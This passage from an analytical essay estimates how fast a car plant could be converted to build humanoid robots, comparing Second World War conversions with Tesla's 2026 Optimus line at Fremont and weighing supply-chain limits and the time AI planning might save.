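| Clear the plant during the wait | 1.5 months; month 8 | Fremont, 2026 | 3 months; month 19 | Tarrytown, 1942–43 |
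| Install the line, build trial units | 2 months; month 10 | Baltimore truck plant | 4 months; month 23 | Fremont, 2026 |
| First sale | 3 months later; month 13 | Chrysler, pilot tank to first shipments | 14 months later; month 37 | Tesla's plan for outside deliveries |
| Planned rate | 12 months after trial units; month 22 | Chrysler's tank plant | 19 months after trial units; month 42 | Eastern's slowest case |

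In both cases, the plant can keep building cars while it waits for tools. In the fast case, the last car leaves around the middle of month 7, the first robot comes off the line in month 10, and the plant reaches its planned rate a year later.

Several of the durations are less certain than they look. Ford's seven months from order to first parts is only a stand-in for the time a company needs to finish drawings and choose tools. The Baltimore changeover took eight weeks including removal of the old line, so two months for installation alone is slightly generous. The four months at Fremont is an upper limit. EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026) reports that Tesla built the last of these cars there on 9 May 2026. If the 46 days of dismantling began immediately, they ended in late June, about four months before Tesla announced the start of production. Digital Today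 reported that Tesla had planned to start in late July or August, so even an experienced manufacturer was too optimistic about this step. The 14 months to a first sale is only Tesla's forecast.

The schedule also assumes that companies today would wait as long for machine tools as they did in 1940 and 1941. That wait might be too long for standard machines and too short for specialised gear grinders if every robot maker ordered them at once. The slow case assumes that almost every step takes a long time, and few projects would be so unlucky. Ford needed only 34 or 35 months for the B-24, partly because it overlapped more of these steps.

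Both cases also assume that suppliers can deliver enough parts, which is probably the least safe assumption. *Humanoid Robot BOM DD*, from the stock-research website jpstock-reports, counts 14 strain-wave gears and eight planetary roller screws in a typical humanoid. It doesn't identify the robot, but its total for the body is consistent with McKinsey's figure of 28 actuators for Optimus. At that count, the plant would need 2.8 million strain-wave gears and 1.6 million roller screws a year. Based on Denain and Rivière's estimate of world gearbox output, it would take 40 percent of the supply.

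McKinsey describes a large car-parts supplier that went from no humanoid business to being a key actuator supplier in under two years. If the gear suppliers started from nothing when the plant ordered its tools and took that long, the fast case would take longer than 22 months. Using planetary gears in the robots would ease the problem, since more companies can make those gears.

To reach the planned rate, the plant would have to finish a robot every 90 seconds during 5,000 working hours a year. A line in Foshan, China, run by Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision, finishes one every 30 minutes, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. The line has 24 assembly stages and a target of 10,000 robots a year. If a robot spends half an hour at each stage, assembly takes 12 hours. A carmaker could divide those 12 hours into 480 jobs of 90 seconds each, or build 20 copies of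 the Foshan line. Copying is less efficient, but it may be quicker because each new line repeats one that already works.

Using an old building saves less time than the schedule might suggest, though it saves more the sooner the tools arrive. Tesla is building a separate Optimus factory in Texas, where construction began on a cleared site in late March 2026. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that most of the main steel frame was up by September. In the fast case the tools don't arrive until month 8, so a company that began a new building on the first day might lose only a few months. It could lose more than a year if the building took about two years, as Todd says Tesla's car and battery factories do.

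### Conditions in 1942 and now

In 1942 car companies had a guaranteed buyer, because the Army and Navy would buy almost anything that worked. Wanek explains that they often paid a company's approved costs plus a fixed fee, so a design change or an expensive first batch could not ruin the company. Robot makers have no purchase guarantee as large. In June 2026 the Chinese government told local governments and state-owned companies to start using humanoids, with a target of roughly 10,000 in commercial use by the end of the year, according to Core Matter's *The Involuted Biped*. That is 1 percent of one year's planned output at Fremont. McKinsey thinks suppliers will not invest in dedicated production lines until they can predict several years of orders, so the lack of a guaranteed buyer slows conversion now.

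Even Unitree, the leading company, has modest plans. It shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and aims to produce 75,000 a year within about five years, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. That would require growth of roughly 70 percent a year. Research and education bring in 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue, and industrial uses only about 9 percent. If robots became good enough to replace many workers, private buyers might provide the demand that Army orders provided in the war.

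No government has ordered carmakers to stop making cars. The City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026) stressed that Tesla would keep building the Model 3 and Model Y there. The two models Tesla gave up had recently sold about 30,000 a year, and their line had room for 100,000. A carmaker will readily convert an underused line like that without an order but will be much slower to convert a busy one, so the lack of an order matters more as more plants are converted.

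The wartime government paid for many of the carmakers' new factories and tools. Wanek describes a current American proposal, the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, that would prepare civilian companies to make weapons, but he considers its proposed $131 million budget too small to have a lasting effect. A large company may not need the help. Tesla, for example, expects to spend about $20 billion on capital projects of all kinds in 2026, according to 易. A small gear maker that expanded would take the same risk as the toolmakers of 1940. The shortage of public money therefore slows the suppliers more than the robot plants.

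In 1942 American companies made the machine tools that American factories needed, so the government could order more and decide who got them. Supply chains for robots cross several borders. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that a robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and says that even American-made components depend heavily on Chinese parts and materials. China controls about 90 percent of the world's capacity for processing rare-earth magnets, according to McKinsey.

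China depends on imports too. The Body Problem reports a 2025 assessment by a US congressional commission, which found that China bought about 70 percent of its precision actuators and 90 percent of its ball screws from abroad. Two Japanese companies and Siemens of Germany held 69 percent of the Chinese market for computer-controlled machine tools. In peacetime, conversion may be faster than in 1942, because companies can buy from a larger world industry and can often switch a modern machine to a new job by changing its program and fixture. In a conflict, export bans could make conversion much slower.

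The 1942 order to stop making cars freed most of the industry's workers at once, but the armed forces then took many of them. A company that closes one car line today frees far fewer workers, though it can expect to keep them. This probably makes converting a single plant a little faster now, but converting dozens at once would be slower because carmakers would have to move workers off cars that were still selling.

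**Existing designs.** Like most of the weapons that wartime plants copied, the G1 already works, and another company could presumably build it under licence on roughly the fast schedule. But each of its arms can carry only two kilograms, and its battery lasts one to two hours, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). No robot in large-scale production can yet do a wide range of factory jobs. This is the biggest disadvantage compared with 1942, because the robots that forecasters care about would follow the slow schedule.

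During the war, the carmakers' trade body also let companies use one another's patents, and by July 1943 more than 22,000 companies were working on the industry's war contracts. Robot makers guard their actuator designs as a competitive advantage, but a government or a dominant AI company might persuade them to share. That would bring more plants closer to the fast case.

### What better planning by AI could shorten

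Forethought argues that AI could increase physical output about tenfold even before robots replace human workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them as they worked. Forethought estimates that this could make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive. It adds another doubling because many office workers would move to manual jobs. These gains multiply to twelvefold, which Forethought rounds down.

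AI could do much of the work of converting a plant. It could check thousands of drawings for parts that do not fit, choose machines, and simulate the line before anyone installed it. It might redraw an aircraft like the Wildcat or the B-24 in days, and it could redesign a part to suit the machines a plant already has. It could also find idle machines at other companies, which wartime officials did badly, and teach new workers one task at a time.

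But a tenfold rise in output does not cut waiting time tenfold. A plant that lacks one gear grinder must still wait while the grinder's maker builds, tests and ships it. AI could help the maker do this faster, but the maker would first need its own machines, materials and skilled people. Making several grinders in parallel would increase the supply without shortening the time to make the first one.

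Durability tests are also hard to speed up. A joint that has to last three years at eight hours a day must survive about 8,800 hours of use, which a test rig running day and night can complete in one year. If the robot will also work day and night, as Todd assumes, the test takes three years. Engineers can increase the load or temperature to wear the joint out sooner, and AI might predict its life from the first signs of damage. The prediction could be wrong for a new material or an unfamiliar task, and the company might learn this only after it had built 100,000 hands. It could accept that risk and sell the robots early, or use them itself while the tests continued.

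How much time AI would save therefore depends on which steps it can shorten. In the fast case, suppose it cuts the first two months of drawing and ordering to two weeks but changes nothing else. The plant would reach its planned rate in about 20 months instead of 22. Now suppose that the tools also arrive in three months because someone ordered them in advance, that installation takes one month, and that output then rises as quickly as it did at Cadillac, which needed six months after building its first tanks. The total falls to ten and a half months.

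One year is therefore conceivable for one plant with a proven design, if AI plans the work well and the tools are already on order. A robot plant may take longer than Cadillac's six months, because Cadillac was already making the tank's engine and gearbox. To build the million robots a month in *AI 2027*, companies would need 60 plants of this size, all buying tools and gears at the same time.
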